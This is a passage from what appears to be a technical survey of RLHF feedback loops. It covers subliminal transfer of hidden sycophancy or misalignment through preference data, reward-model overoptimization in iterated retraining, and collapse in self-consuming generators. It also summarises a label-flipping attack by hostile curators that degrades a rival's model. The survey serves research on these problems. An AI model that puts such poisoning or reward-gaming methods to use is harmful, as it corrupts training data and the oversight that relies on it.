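Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a general explanation. They start from the finding that a model's log-probabilities are approximately linear in the following sense:

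$$\log \Pr(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \psi(p, r),\, \phi(s) \rangle.$$

Here $r$ is an answer to the prompt $p$, and $s$ is a standing instruction that describes some behavior, such as always agreeing with the user. The functions $\psi$ and $\phi$ turn text into long lists of numbers, so each training example and each behavior corresponds to a direction. An example about cooking has almost no connection with agreeing too readily, but the two directions will rarely be exactly perpendicular, so the example pushes the student very slightly towards the behavior or away from it.

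Such pushes add up if they tend in the same direction. Suppose each pair pushes by 0.01 on average, with a random scatter of 1. Over 100 pairs, the total push is about 1 and the scatter about 10, so the scatter hides the push. Over 100,000 pairs, the push is about 1,000, roughly three times the scatter of 316. Reading individual pairs would not reveal the effect. The argument relies on an inexact approximation and doesn't predict which behaviors will appear, but it is consistent with the failure of filtering and the large number of pairs the effect required.

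One interpretation, from MIT lecture notes, is that such effects amplify tendencies the model already had, which makes them a little like sharpening. The two models don't need to be closely related, since Aden-Ali and colleagues found that the effects can cross from one model family to another.

Keeping the student close to its starting point may not prevent them either. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) deliberately hid a trait in the data and found that a larger $\beta$ in DPO strengthened its transfer. They suggest that constraints favor simple changes to the model, and that adopting a general trait is simpler than learning the details of many unrelated answers.

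Detection looks more promising. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the written instruction that best explains a dataset. On preference pairs with a hidden tendency towards sycophancy or misalignment, the search produced instructions that described the trait, even when it used a different model from the one that built the data. Where the trait comes from an ordinary pair of teachers, a developer can also measure it in both before generating any data. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing models with similar rates of sycophancy, though that protects only against traits someone has thought to measure.

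## Reward models retrained on the output they scored

A reward model is most accurate on answers like those in its training data, and training a policy against it moves the policy's answers away from that data. Iterated RLHF deals with this by updating the reward model as the policy changes. The policy generates new pairs of answers, people or a stand-in for them label the pairs, and developers retrain the reward model on the labels before training the policy again. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama among the systems built this way.

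When a reward model is retrained on the answers it scored, the policy that wrote them determines what the new reward model learns. This helps if the policy has moved towards answers that the old reward model overrates, because those answers now get labels. But retraining can leave a mistake in the reward model uncorrected if the policy has stopped writing the answers that would reveal it.

Suppose a reward model again scores A, B and C as 1, 2 and 0, putting the pleasing answer, B, ahead of the correct one, A. Only comparisons of A with B can expose this mistake. They make up about a fifth of the pairs both from the starting policy and after one exact update with $\beta = 1$, but only one pair in 26 after three updates and one in 187 after five. Developers therefore need far fewer new labels to find the mistake if they collect them early.

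*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a trade-off in how often to collect labels: frequent collection wastes some of the information in them, while infrequent collection lets the policy drift toward outputs that the reward model scores unreliably. Reusing old labels is cheaper than collecting new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model after policy updates, giving more weight to old answers that the new policy is likely to write. This improved results on summaries and chat, but reweighting can't make up for answers missing from the old data.

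### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the loop for four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human labelers, and its score served as the true reward. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The larger reward model labeled the pairs, a 70-million-parameter reward model trained on the labels, and the policy then trained against the smaller one for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

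The researchers varied three parts of the procedure:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the new reward model | The latest round, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds worked best |
| Reward for the policy | The latest reward model, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with their averaged parameters | Little difference |
| Where the policy restarts | The supervised model, the last policy, or a point in between | The supervised model was safest |

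In the first round, the true reward rose and then collapsed, falling below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive true reward even at that divergence, whichever data the reward model used. The gap between the small model's scores and the true reward narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The averages also hid some of the overoptimization, because the mismatch between the full distributions of scores grew again at high divergence in every round.

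By the fourth round, the reward model that kept all the data had trained on 4,000 labeled pairs instead of 1,000, so some of its advantage comes from having more labels. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. Because that comparison holds the number of labels fixed, it is better evidence that labels on the policy's current answers help more than labels on its old ones. The first-round result was also easy to beat, since 1,000 pairs is very little data for a reward model.

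Restarting from the last policy went badly. When runs did this with sampled data, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had become less varied, which limited what later training could do. Starting from a point between the old starting model and the last policy gave steady gains on average, but the worst runs did not recover. With a reward model of 160 million parameters, this option improved considerably, and combining the scores of several reward models came close to the results from keeping all the data.

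Wolf and colleagues connect the loop to the theory of performative prediction, which studies models that affect their own future data. In that theory, a reward model is stable if training a policy against it, labeling the policy's answers and retraining on those labels produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition. Even a stable reward model can be flawed, because it may score all the policy's current answers correctly but misjudge better answers that the policy doesn't yet write.

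### The judge as a follower

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show how the loop can settle at such a point. They treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, is the follower, and its response is to fit the labels on the policy's answers as well as it can:

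$$\phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\,\ell(x,y;\phi) + \Omega(\phi),$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one labeled answer and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the parameters moderate. The policy's usual objective, $J(\theta,\phi)$, is its average score from the reward model minus the KL penalty.

A leader that takes the follower's response into account maximizes $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$. Because $\theta$ now appears in two places, the chain rule splits the gradient into two parts:

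$$\nabla_\theta F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J}_{\text{parameter-steering term}}.$$

The ordinary policy gradient treats the reward model as fixed. The parameter-steering term measures how changing the policy would affect its score by changing the next reward model. Standard iterated RLHF retrains the reward model but uses only the ordinary gradient.

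To calculate the steering term, Gauthier and colleagues use an influence function, a tool from statistics that measures how a fitted model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For the reward model it is

$$\mathcal{I}(x,y) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\, \ell(x,y;\phi^*),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward model's training loss. The full gradient is then the same as an ordinary policy gradient with a modified reward,

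$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal{I}(x,y) \big\rangle,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the reward model's scores on the policy's answers. The added product is the change in the policy's average score that would follow from giving this answer more weight in the next retraining. If the reward model overrates an answer, an accurate label will usually bring scores down, so the product is negative and the modified reward is lower than the original.

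### A policy that writes answers twice as long as it should

A one-dimensional example shows what happens without the steering term. Suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length $y$, in hundreds of words, and the true reward peaks at 200 words:

$$U(y) = 10\,e^{-0.3(y-2)^2}.$$

The reward model can only score an answer in proportion to its length, $r = wy$, so it cannot represent a peak. After every change in the policy, it is retrained on the true reward of the policy's current answer, which sets $w = U(y)/y$. A penalty of $0.1y^2$ replaces the KL penalty. The ordinary gradient is then $U(y)/y - 0.2y$, and the steering term is $U'(y) - U(y)/y$.

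| Length in words | True reward | Ordinary gradient | Steering term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.41 | 7.21 | −2.96 | 4.24 |
| 200 | 10.00 | 4.60 | −5.00 | −0.40 |
| 300 | 7.41 | 1.87 | −6.91 | −5.04 |
| 396 | 3.14 | 0.00 | −4.50 | −4.50 |

With the ordinary gradient alone, the policy overshoots the best length and stops at 396 words, where it gets less than a third of the possible reward. Using the full gradient makes it stop at about 194 words, with a true reward of 9.99.

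At 396 words, the reward model scores the policy's answer correctly, and retraining it again changes nothing. But it still wrongly predicts that a longer answer would be better. Retraining has made the predicted gain smaller, with $w$ falling from 7.4 at 100 words to 0.8 at 396, but it can't make $w$ negative while the true reward is positive. Gauthier and colleagues describe the feedback as reinforcing the reward model's errors, but in this example it would be more accurate to say that the feedback never corrects the error about longer answers.

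In a version proved for many dimensions, the reward model takes small training steps instead of retraining completely. The policy never leaves the line set by the reward model's initial weights, and for suitable settings it settles beyond the best point on that line. A more flexible reward model can instead fail because, by the time new labels have corrected its scores for one kind of overrated answer, the policy has moved on to another kind that the data don't cover.

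When labels are numerical scores, the full gradient works because retraining makes the reward model's average score equal the average true reward. This holds if the model minimizes squared error on the current policy's answers and can freely add a constant to all its scores, since its average error on those answers is then zero. $F$ is therefore the true reward minus the penalty. This exact result doesn't carry over to preference pairs, where a constant added to every score cancels out, but Gauthier and colleagues derive a steering term for pairs as well.

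### Correcting for the next retraining

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the steering term back to the policy's objective with an adjustable weight. The exact term requires inverting $H$, which is impractical for a large reward model. They therefore ignore $H$ and count only an answer's effect on its own score. With squared error, this gives

$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

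which lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones. The correction is largest where one label would change the score most. For preference pairs, the reward model's overconfidence that one answer beats the other replaces the difference between $r$ and $U$.

This "relaxed" version needs the true reward of every answer the policy considers, which developers don't have. A "lookahead" version instead uses the change in the reward model's predictions after the last retraining. If retraining lowered an answer's score, the old score was probably too high, and the new one may be too.

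The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss has a single, well-defined minimum. In a small neural network, this assumption failed at all 81 points where the researchers checked it. Even so, the approximate correction pushed the policy in nearly the same direction as the version with $H$ (average cosine similarity 0.956).

Two simulations tested the relaxed version. In the first, the reward model was linear and an answer was a list of 50 numbers, only three of which affected the true reward. Standard training increasingly exploited the 47 irrelevant numbers, and the true reward fell. With the correction, the policy ended close to the best answer. In the second, the reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent answers. Over 4,000 rounds, standard training approached the best answer and then drifted away, while corrected training reached it.

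The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, and training made the highest-scoring answer more likely. The reward model then learned from a comparison of that answer with one by a frozen copy of the original Llama model, which also supplied the labels. Qwen3.5-9B compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

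| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version had much more information to train on. It used the frozen model's preferences for all eight candidates, while standard training used a label only for the one it had selected. Lookahead FPO is a fairer comparison, but its lead is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. All the Llama runs used a single random seed.

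The labels are an even bigger limitation because the frozen model scored an answer by how likely it found the words, which makes the "true" preference in this experiment much like the self-reward in sharpening. A policy that follows that preference more closely should stay nearer to the original Llama model, which might be enough to make it more truthful than a policy that has drifted. The comparisons don't include the original model, so they can't show whether standard training made the policy worse or just improved it less. The simulations are much better evidence for collapse than the Llama experiment.

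### Why one loop improves and another collapses

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining reduces overoptimization, while Gauthier and colleagues found that it can leave the policy stuck far from the best answer. The set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Wolf and colleagues, best configuration | Gauthier and colleagues, neural simulation | Gauthier and colleagues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | 7-billion-parameter reward model | Exact true reward | Frozen copy of the starting model |
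| Reward model | Language model with 70 million parameters | Two layers of 32 units | Larger network, but only its last layer trains |
| Data kept | All rounds | Last 50 answers | New pair only |
| Policy's starting point | Supervised model every time | Previous policy | Previous policy |
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 | 500 |

Label quality can't explain the disagreement, because in both studies the labels came from the same source that defined the true reward, and the simulation that collapsed had perfect labels. The reward model's capacity and the data it kept are more likely causes. Gauthier and colleagues tested both in their neural simulation. Enlarging the two layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping every past answer did the same for the small network, but enlarging the store from one answer to 500 didn't reliably help.

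The length example shows why a reward model needs both varied data and the flexibility to fit it. Any reward model that can represent a peak can learn one from true rewards of 7.4, 10 and 7.4 at 100, 200 and 300 words. A flexible reward model that has seen only answers of 396 words cannot tell whether shorter or longer answers are better. A model that scores in proportion to length will favor longer answers whatever data it keeps.

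Restarting the policy from the supervised model each time probably helps too. Wolf and colleagues' reward models did reasonably well with only the latest data when the policy was restarted this way, since it then produced answers similar to those from earlier rounds. Their runs that continued from the last policy look more like the collapse in the simulations.

Retraining a reward model on the output it scored provably works under good conditions. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a policy that optimizes the latest reward estimate, with no bonus for exploration. The proof assumes that preference labels are accurate, the candidate reward models include the true one, all past data is kept and the reference model is fixed. The total shortfall from the ideal policy over $T$ rounds then grows only as $\log T$, so the average shortfall per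 round shrinks towards zero.

Their proof relies on the KL penalty to keep answers from disappearing. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer's probability can change by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ from the reference model. With $\beta = 1$, A would keep at least 37% of its original probability, so later pairs could still expose a mistake about it. With $\beta = 0.1$, its probability could fall by a factor of 22,000, so the guarantee is correspondingly weak. Wolf and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.0001.

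Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves a stronger result for a narrower goal. If every candidate reward model scores one answer above the rest by a clear margin, the total loss from following the reward model's top choice stays bounded no matter how many rounds there are. The policy itself may still give other answers, because the penalty keeps it random.

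These theorems' assumptions rule out the failures in the simulations, where the reward model couldn't represent the truth or the evidence had been discarded. Some evidence from practice supports keeping old data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system in which the reward model trained on a growing set of preferences and its accuracy on old batches held steady or rose slightly as new ones were added. But *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier online algorithms "tank" after a number of batches, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that poor choices of sampling and reference model can make repeated preference training oscillate or lose variety.

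### When an AI judge supplies the labels

The findings about data, capacity and restarts should carry over to AI labels, because both studies already used AI labels in their language-model experiments. Those experiments measured how well the loop's results matched the preferences of the model that supplied the labels. Retraining does not show whether people would agree with those preferences.

Suppose the AI judge in the length example rates 300-word answers highest, while people still prefer 200 words. Standard training against this judge ends at about 467 words, with a true reward of 1.2. The full gradient ends at about 290 words, with a true reward of 7.8. The steering term still helps a lot, because it removes the error that the reward model adds to the judge's. But it moves the policy toward the length the judge rates highest, and more rounds won't bring it closer to 200 words. Lookahead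 FPO has the same limit. If the reward model and the judge share a bias, retraining doesn't change the biased scores, so the correction applies no penalty.

If an AI judge is consistent and its preferences fit the assumptions, the guarantees proved by Wu and colleagues and by Kang apply to the judge's reward instead of the true one. The judge may also become less accurate, as a reward model does, when the policy's answers grow less like the judge's training data.

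If a reward model labels the pairs used to retrain it, the loop loses its outside signal. *AERO* (2026) describes a system that avoids this, in which a group of reward models labels the pairs its members agree on and an outside source labels the uncertain ones. Both kinds train the policy, but only the outside labels train the reward models, because training them on their own labels would gradually corrupt them. West-of-N, which trains a new reward model on pairs that an earlier one selected, improved results in a single round, but this is weak evidence of what would happen over many rounds.

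A few human labels can correct a biased judge here too, but only if they cover the policy's current outputs. Reweighting old labels becomes unreliable as the policy changes, so developers would need to reserve part of the human labeling budget for each round.

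## Successive generations trained on curated output

Some training loops form without any developer planning them. The image generator Midjourney produces four pictures for each request, and users pick one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects these chosen pictures, and later models can train on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* to study what happens over many generations when each model trains on the outputs people kept from the previous one.

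### Copying without choosing

Training successive models on earlier models' output without any selection tends to lead to model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this indiscriminate training causes irreversible defects and makes rare kinds of output disappear, as Zhang, Wei and Zhang recount in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026).

The three-answer example shows why. A (correct), B (wrong but pleasing) and C (poor) again start at 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. Suppose each new model copies the frequencies in 100 answers sampled from the previous one. The expected share of each answer stays the same, but every round adds random error, and an answer that drops out of the sample can't come back. The chance that two random answers differ falls by 1% per round on average, from 62% at the start to about 23% after 100 rounds. Eventually only one answer survives, with a 20%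 chance that it is A, 50% B and 30% C. The expected true reward stays at 0.90 throughout, but each loop ends with a reward of 2 if A survives, 1 if B does and 0 if C does.

Chen (2025) gives a more general account in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*. If each round trains on $m$ sampled outputs, the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, moves towards a level no higher than about $\log m$. The proof assumes that the slope of the entropy function changes at a bounded rate, but this isn't true of ordinary entropy when probabilities approach zero, as they do during collapse.

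The case for mixing in outside data is firmer. If a share $w$ of each round's data comes from an outside source with entropy $H$, the mixture's entropy is at least $wH$, because mixing two distributions never gives less entropy than the weighted average of their entropies. In Chen's tests with distilgpt2, a very small language model, the variety of phrases shrank quickly when the model trained only on its own text. Mixing in 10% outside data preserved both the variety and the model's ability to predict real text.

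Chen counts human feedback as one of these outside sources of variety. But when people choose between a model's own outputs, they add information about their preferences, and their choices usually narrow the range of outputs.

### Keeping the preferred of two answers

Suppose the current model $p_t$ writes two answers independently, a person picks one according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the next model trains only on the picks. The kept answer is $y$ if $y$ came first and won, or came second and won. These two cases are equally likely, so

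$$p_{t+1}(y) = 2\,p_t(y)\sum_{y'} p_t(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

The sum is the chance that $y$ beats a random answer from the current model. An answer that wins exactly half its comparisons keeps its share, and one that always wins doubles it. For A, the sum is $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.3 \times 0.88 = 0.73$, so its share rises from 0.20 to 0.29. Repeating the update gives:

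| Rounds | A, B, C | Mean true reward | Variance of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.29, 0.52, 0.19 | 1.11 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.76, 0.24, 0.01 | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

With $K$ candidates instead of two, an answer's share can grow by at most a factor of $K$ in one round. As $K$ grows, the update approaches $p_{t+1}(y) \propto p_t(y)\,e^{r(y)}$, which is the exact RLHF solution with $\beta = 1$. After $t$ rounds of this update, the result is the same as RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$, without training a reward model or using the rejected answers.

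Ferbach and colleagues prove that the reward rises for any $K$. If $r_*$ is the highest reward the starting model can reach, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

For two candidates the proof is short. Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the values of $e^r$ for the two answers. Bradley–Terry picks each answer with probability proportional to its $u$, so the expected value of the pick is $(u_1^2+u_2^2)/(u_1+u_2)$. This exceeds the plain average of the two by

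$$\frac{(u_1-u_2)^2}{2(u_1+u_2)} \;\ge\; \frac{(u_1-u_2)^2}{4e^{r_*}},$$

and the average of $(u_1-u_2)^2$ is twice the variance. The gain in each round therefore depends on how much the answers differ in reward. Since the total gain can't exceed $e^{r_*}$, the variance must shrink to zero.

If the starting model gives the best answers some probability, the loop converges to those answers in their original proportions, so two equally good answers would both remain. Exact ties are rare in language, though, and with finite samples, the same random drift that occurs without selection would gradually remove even tied answers.

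The theorem assumes that everyone chooses by one fixed reward, that each model reproduces the kept data perfectly, and that the data are unlimited. If the choosers share a bias towards B, the theorem implies that B takes over, much as repeated filtering ended at a fixed verifier's center. With limited data, a rare good answer can also vanish before selection makes it more common. If a model produces that answer with probability 0.001 and people keep the winners of 1,000 pairs, there is at least a 13% chance that the answer is not among them.

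Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on two-dimensional point sets and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An image generator made 50,000 pictures per round, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. A second reward, the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, was not intended to favor any class, but the class proportions still became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

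### What a share of real data does

Now let a share $s$ of each round's data be curated output, and let the rest come from a fixed reference distribution $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, such as real data:

$$p_{t+1}(y) = (1-s)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + s\,p_t(y)\,H_t(y),$$

where $H_t(y)$ is the factor by which curation changes the share of $y$. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a loop starting from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ keeps a higher average $e^r$ than the reference in every later round. They also prove that the model stays close to the reference if $s < 1/K$, with

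$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \log\frac{1-s}{1-sK}.$$

The bound follows because choosing among $K$ candidates multiplies an answer's share of the data by at most $K$. With Midjourney's four candidates, the proof requires less than a quarter of the data to be synthetic, but this is a limit of the proof rather than a known threshold for collapse. If a fraction $s$ of the data is synthetic, every answer keeps at least $1-s$ times its share in the reference data, whatever the pool size, so the loop can't collapse completely when the set of answers is finite.

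This protection lowers the reward when the choosers are right. With pairs and half real data, the three answers settle at shares of about 0.32, 0.47 and 0.21, for a mean true reward of 1.12, whereas the purely synthetic loop approaches 2. When the choosers wrongly rank B first, half real data gives a mean of 0.97, slightly below the 1.00 of a loop that ends with B alone. But A keeps about 17% of the output, so later human comparisons could still expose the mistake.

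In Ferbach and colleagues' image experiment, when one third of the data was synthetic, the ten classes stayed roughly equal, and the reward rose for a few rounds and then leveled off.

### Hostile choosers

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. A fraction $\varphi$ of choosers follow a hostile reward $\tilde r$, and the rest follow the ordinary users' reward $r$. With a large pool of candidates, one round changes the average of $e^r$ by exactly

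$$(1-\varphi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[e^{r},e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}.$$

Wei and Zhang prove bounds with the same two parts. If the hostile choosers still tend to pick answers that users like, the covariance is positive and the reward keeps rising. If the covariance is negative, the outcome depends on which part is larger.

Hostile choosers, who rank the three answers (with rewards of 0, 1 and 2) in reverse, must make up more than 58% of all choosers to lower the average of $e^r$ in the first round. But a smaller group can still do lasting harm. With 30% hostile choosers, the loop settles at 76% A, the best answer, and 24% C, the worst, while B disappears. The mean true reward still rises from its starting value to 1.53. Below about 12%, hostile choosers have no lasting effect and A takes over.

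Mixing in real data reduces the harm but doesn't remove its cause. When 70% of choosers are hostile, one round lowers the mean true reward from 0.90 to 0.74, or to 0.82 if half of the data is real. Wei and Zhang's guarantee of improvement over the real data also fails when the covariance is negative.

They also design an attack in which the attacker learns ordinary users' preferences from its own platform. The attacker then looks for a limited number of labels to flip that make the covariance as negative as possible while keeping the hostile reward close to the real one. They report that the attack worked on artificial and real-world datasets.

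### The owner chooses, then the public

A company usually filters its model's output before the public sees it. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, model this as a loop with two choosers. The owner picks outputs by its own reward and trains the next model on them. The public then picks from that model's output by a different reward, and these picks join the data for later rounds. The paper describes three outcomes:

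| Favorite answers of owner and public | What survives |
|---|---|
| The same | The shared favorites, with everything else disappearing exponentially fast |
| Partly the same | Only the favorites they share |
| Entirely different | Among the owner's favorites, the ones the public likes best |

Variety disappears fastest when the owner and the public agree completely. If they agree only in part, whatever only one of them values most disappears. If they have no favorites in common, the owner decides what is available and the public chooses from it.

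The owner's advantage is harder to justify than the other two outcomes. With large pools, each choice multiplies an answer's probability by the exponential of the chooser's reward, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If the owner's next choice starts from the public's picks, the winner is the answer with the highest sum of the two rewards, which may be a compromise that neither side ranks first. If instead the next model equals the owner's selection from the current one, as in the paper's idealized equations, the public's picks have no effect. The owner's advantage must therefore depend on some intermediate way of feeding the public's picks back.

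Falahati and colleagues also state an impossibility theorem. Unless owner and public have the same favorites, no such process can meet all three of these conditions:

- answers that only one side ranks first keep some probability
- swapping the two sides' preferences leaves the outcome unchanged
- the outcome doesn't depend on the starting model

The reason is that taking turns eliminates answers without both sides' support, and the survivors keep the proportions they had at the start.

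In a simulation with points on a plane, the owner and the public each preferred points inside their own circle. The points gathered where the circles overlapped or, when they didn't overlap, in the part of the owner's circle that the public liked best. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 with preferences about the number of words in a response. When the preferred ranges didn't overlap, responses settled at around 4 words. The public wanted 5 or 6, but the paper gives the owner's range as 1 to 3 words in one place and 3 to 4 in another. The result supports the owner's advantage if the range was 3 to 4, but looks like a compromise if it was 1 to 3.

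### Several preferences at random

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues replace the turns with a random draw. For each selection, the chooser uses reward $r_1$ with probability $q$ and $r_2$ otherwise. With a large pool, the update is

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_1(y)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(y)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r_2}]}\right].$$

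The same equation applies to hostile choosers, because a saboteur and a minority with unusual tastes are mathematically identical. This paper counts the 24% share that C kept in the hostile example as preserved diversity.

The two preferences balance because rarity helps. As answers favored by $r_1$ become scarce, the average $\mathbb{E}[e^{r_1}]$ falls, and each remaining one gets a larger boost whenever $r_1$ makes the choice. The proof assumes that each reward has its own region of nearly best answers, that the regions don't overlap, and that every answer outside them loses probability in every round. The region favored by $r_1$ then keeps a long-run share between

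$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2},$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much each reward also favors the other's region. As the rewards grow further apart, both limits approach $q$. With ordinary users making 70% of the choices and opponents 30%, the limits are 65% and 81%, and the actual share of A is 76%.

The paper interprets this outcome as a weighted Nash bargaining solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. Here a share $\alpha$ of answers comes from the first region and the rest from the second, and "no deal" means the other side gets everything. The gains are then proportional to $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and the weighted product $\alpha^q(1-\alpha)^{1-q}$ is highest at $\alpha = q$.

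This analysis considers only mixtures of the two regions. If two equally large groups have opposite rewards for A and C but both score B at 1.6, B would replace both A and C, because its boost exceeds 1 even when A and C each have half the output. Everyone would get a decent answer, but the output would lose its variety. In a simulation in the paper, two clusters of output similarly merged into a compromise when the two best points were less than about 2 units apart.

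The impossibility theorem also does not always hold under random choice. When B scores only 1 with both groups, the even split ends with A and C at one half each, provided all three answers are present at the start. This outcome meets all three conditions, so the theorem must apply to taking turns rather than to every repeated Bradley–Terry process.

Pool size matters even more for preference data, because choosing between pairs removes the balance between A and C. If 70% of choosers prefer A, 30% prefer C, and each picks their favorite 88% of the time, A beats C in $0.7 \times 0.88 + 0.3 \times 0.12 = 65\%$ of comparisons, however rare C has become. C's share therefore shrinks every round until it vanishes. In a larger pool, a chooser who likes C can pick it out from among many copies of A. With these numbers, C dies out with pools of four and survives with pools of five. Pairwise choice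 protects the model when the minority is hostile, but it also erases the preferences of a legitimate minority. The paper's own tests of pool size start at 16.

Its experiments with images generally support using several preferences. On CIFAR-10, rewarding one class left almost no variety, with a class entropy of 0.03. Rewarding two classes equally often gave 1.10, and rewarding five gave 1.69. But when one of the two rewards was used for only 30% of the choices, entropy was 0.04, although a 30–70 split between two classes would give 0.61. The minority class had almost vanished, either because the rewards overlapped or because the training was imperfect.

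The closest test to ordinary alignment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds. In each round the model wrote 500 answers, a reward model for either helpfulness or safety selected among them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. Using only one reward model improved the quality it scored and worsened the other. Switching evenly between the two kept both qualities at competitive levels and preserved more variety. About 60% of two-word phrases were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% with a single reward. The model still got worse at predicting ordinary text, though by less than with a single reward.

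### Several models that learn from each other

Web data contains the output of many models. Zhang and colleagues study two models that each train on real data, their own output and the other model's output. People curate some of the synthetic data. With enough real data and under standard smoothness conditions, the two models converge to a single stable point. The researchers then examine how that point moves when one model gets slightly more curated data.

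For one model alone, curation that directly targets its users' reward helps. With two, the effect passes through the other model and comes back. In a simplified case, a model's state $\theta$ settles where

$$\theta = W\theta + \lambda a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = (I-W)^{-1}\lambda a.$$

Here $a$ is the direction in which curated data push the model, $\lambda$ is the amount of curation, and the matrix $W$ describes the feedback through the other model. Suppose users care only about the first coordinate of $\theta$, and

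$$a = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}0.18 & 0.36\\0.36 & 0.72\end{pmatrix}.$$

The curated data raise the first coordinate, as users want. But the feedback strongly amplifies movements in which both coordinates rise or fall together, with the second counting double. The drop in the second coordinate therefore lowers the first too, and the final position is $(-0.8, -4.6)$ for each unit of curation, which means more curation leaves users worse off. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a different matrix, but one of that matrix's eigenvalues is −1.64, so repeated training would move away from the stable point instead of reaching it.

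In their main experiment, they trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one for simulated users who preferred warm colors and one for users who preferred cool colors. Raising the curated share of the warm model's data from 50% to 60% increased its reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but reduced it in a setting with a larger share. The cool model's images may simply have had the wrong colors for the warm model's users, which would make this a case of conflicting preferences and weaker evidence for the subtler reversal in the matrix example.

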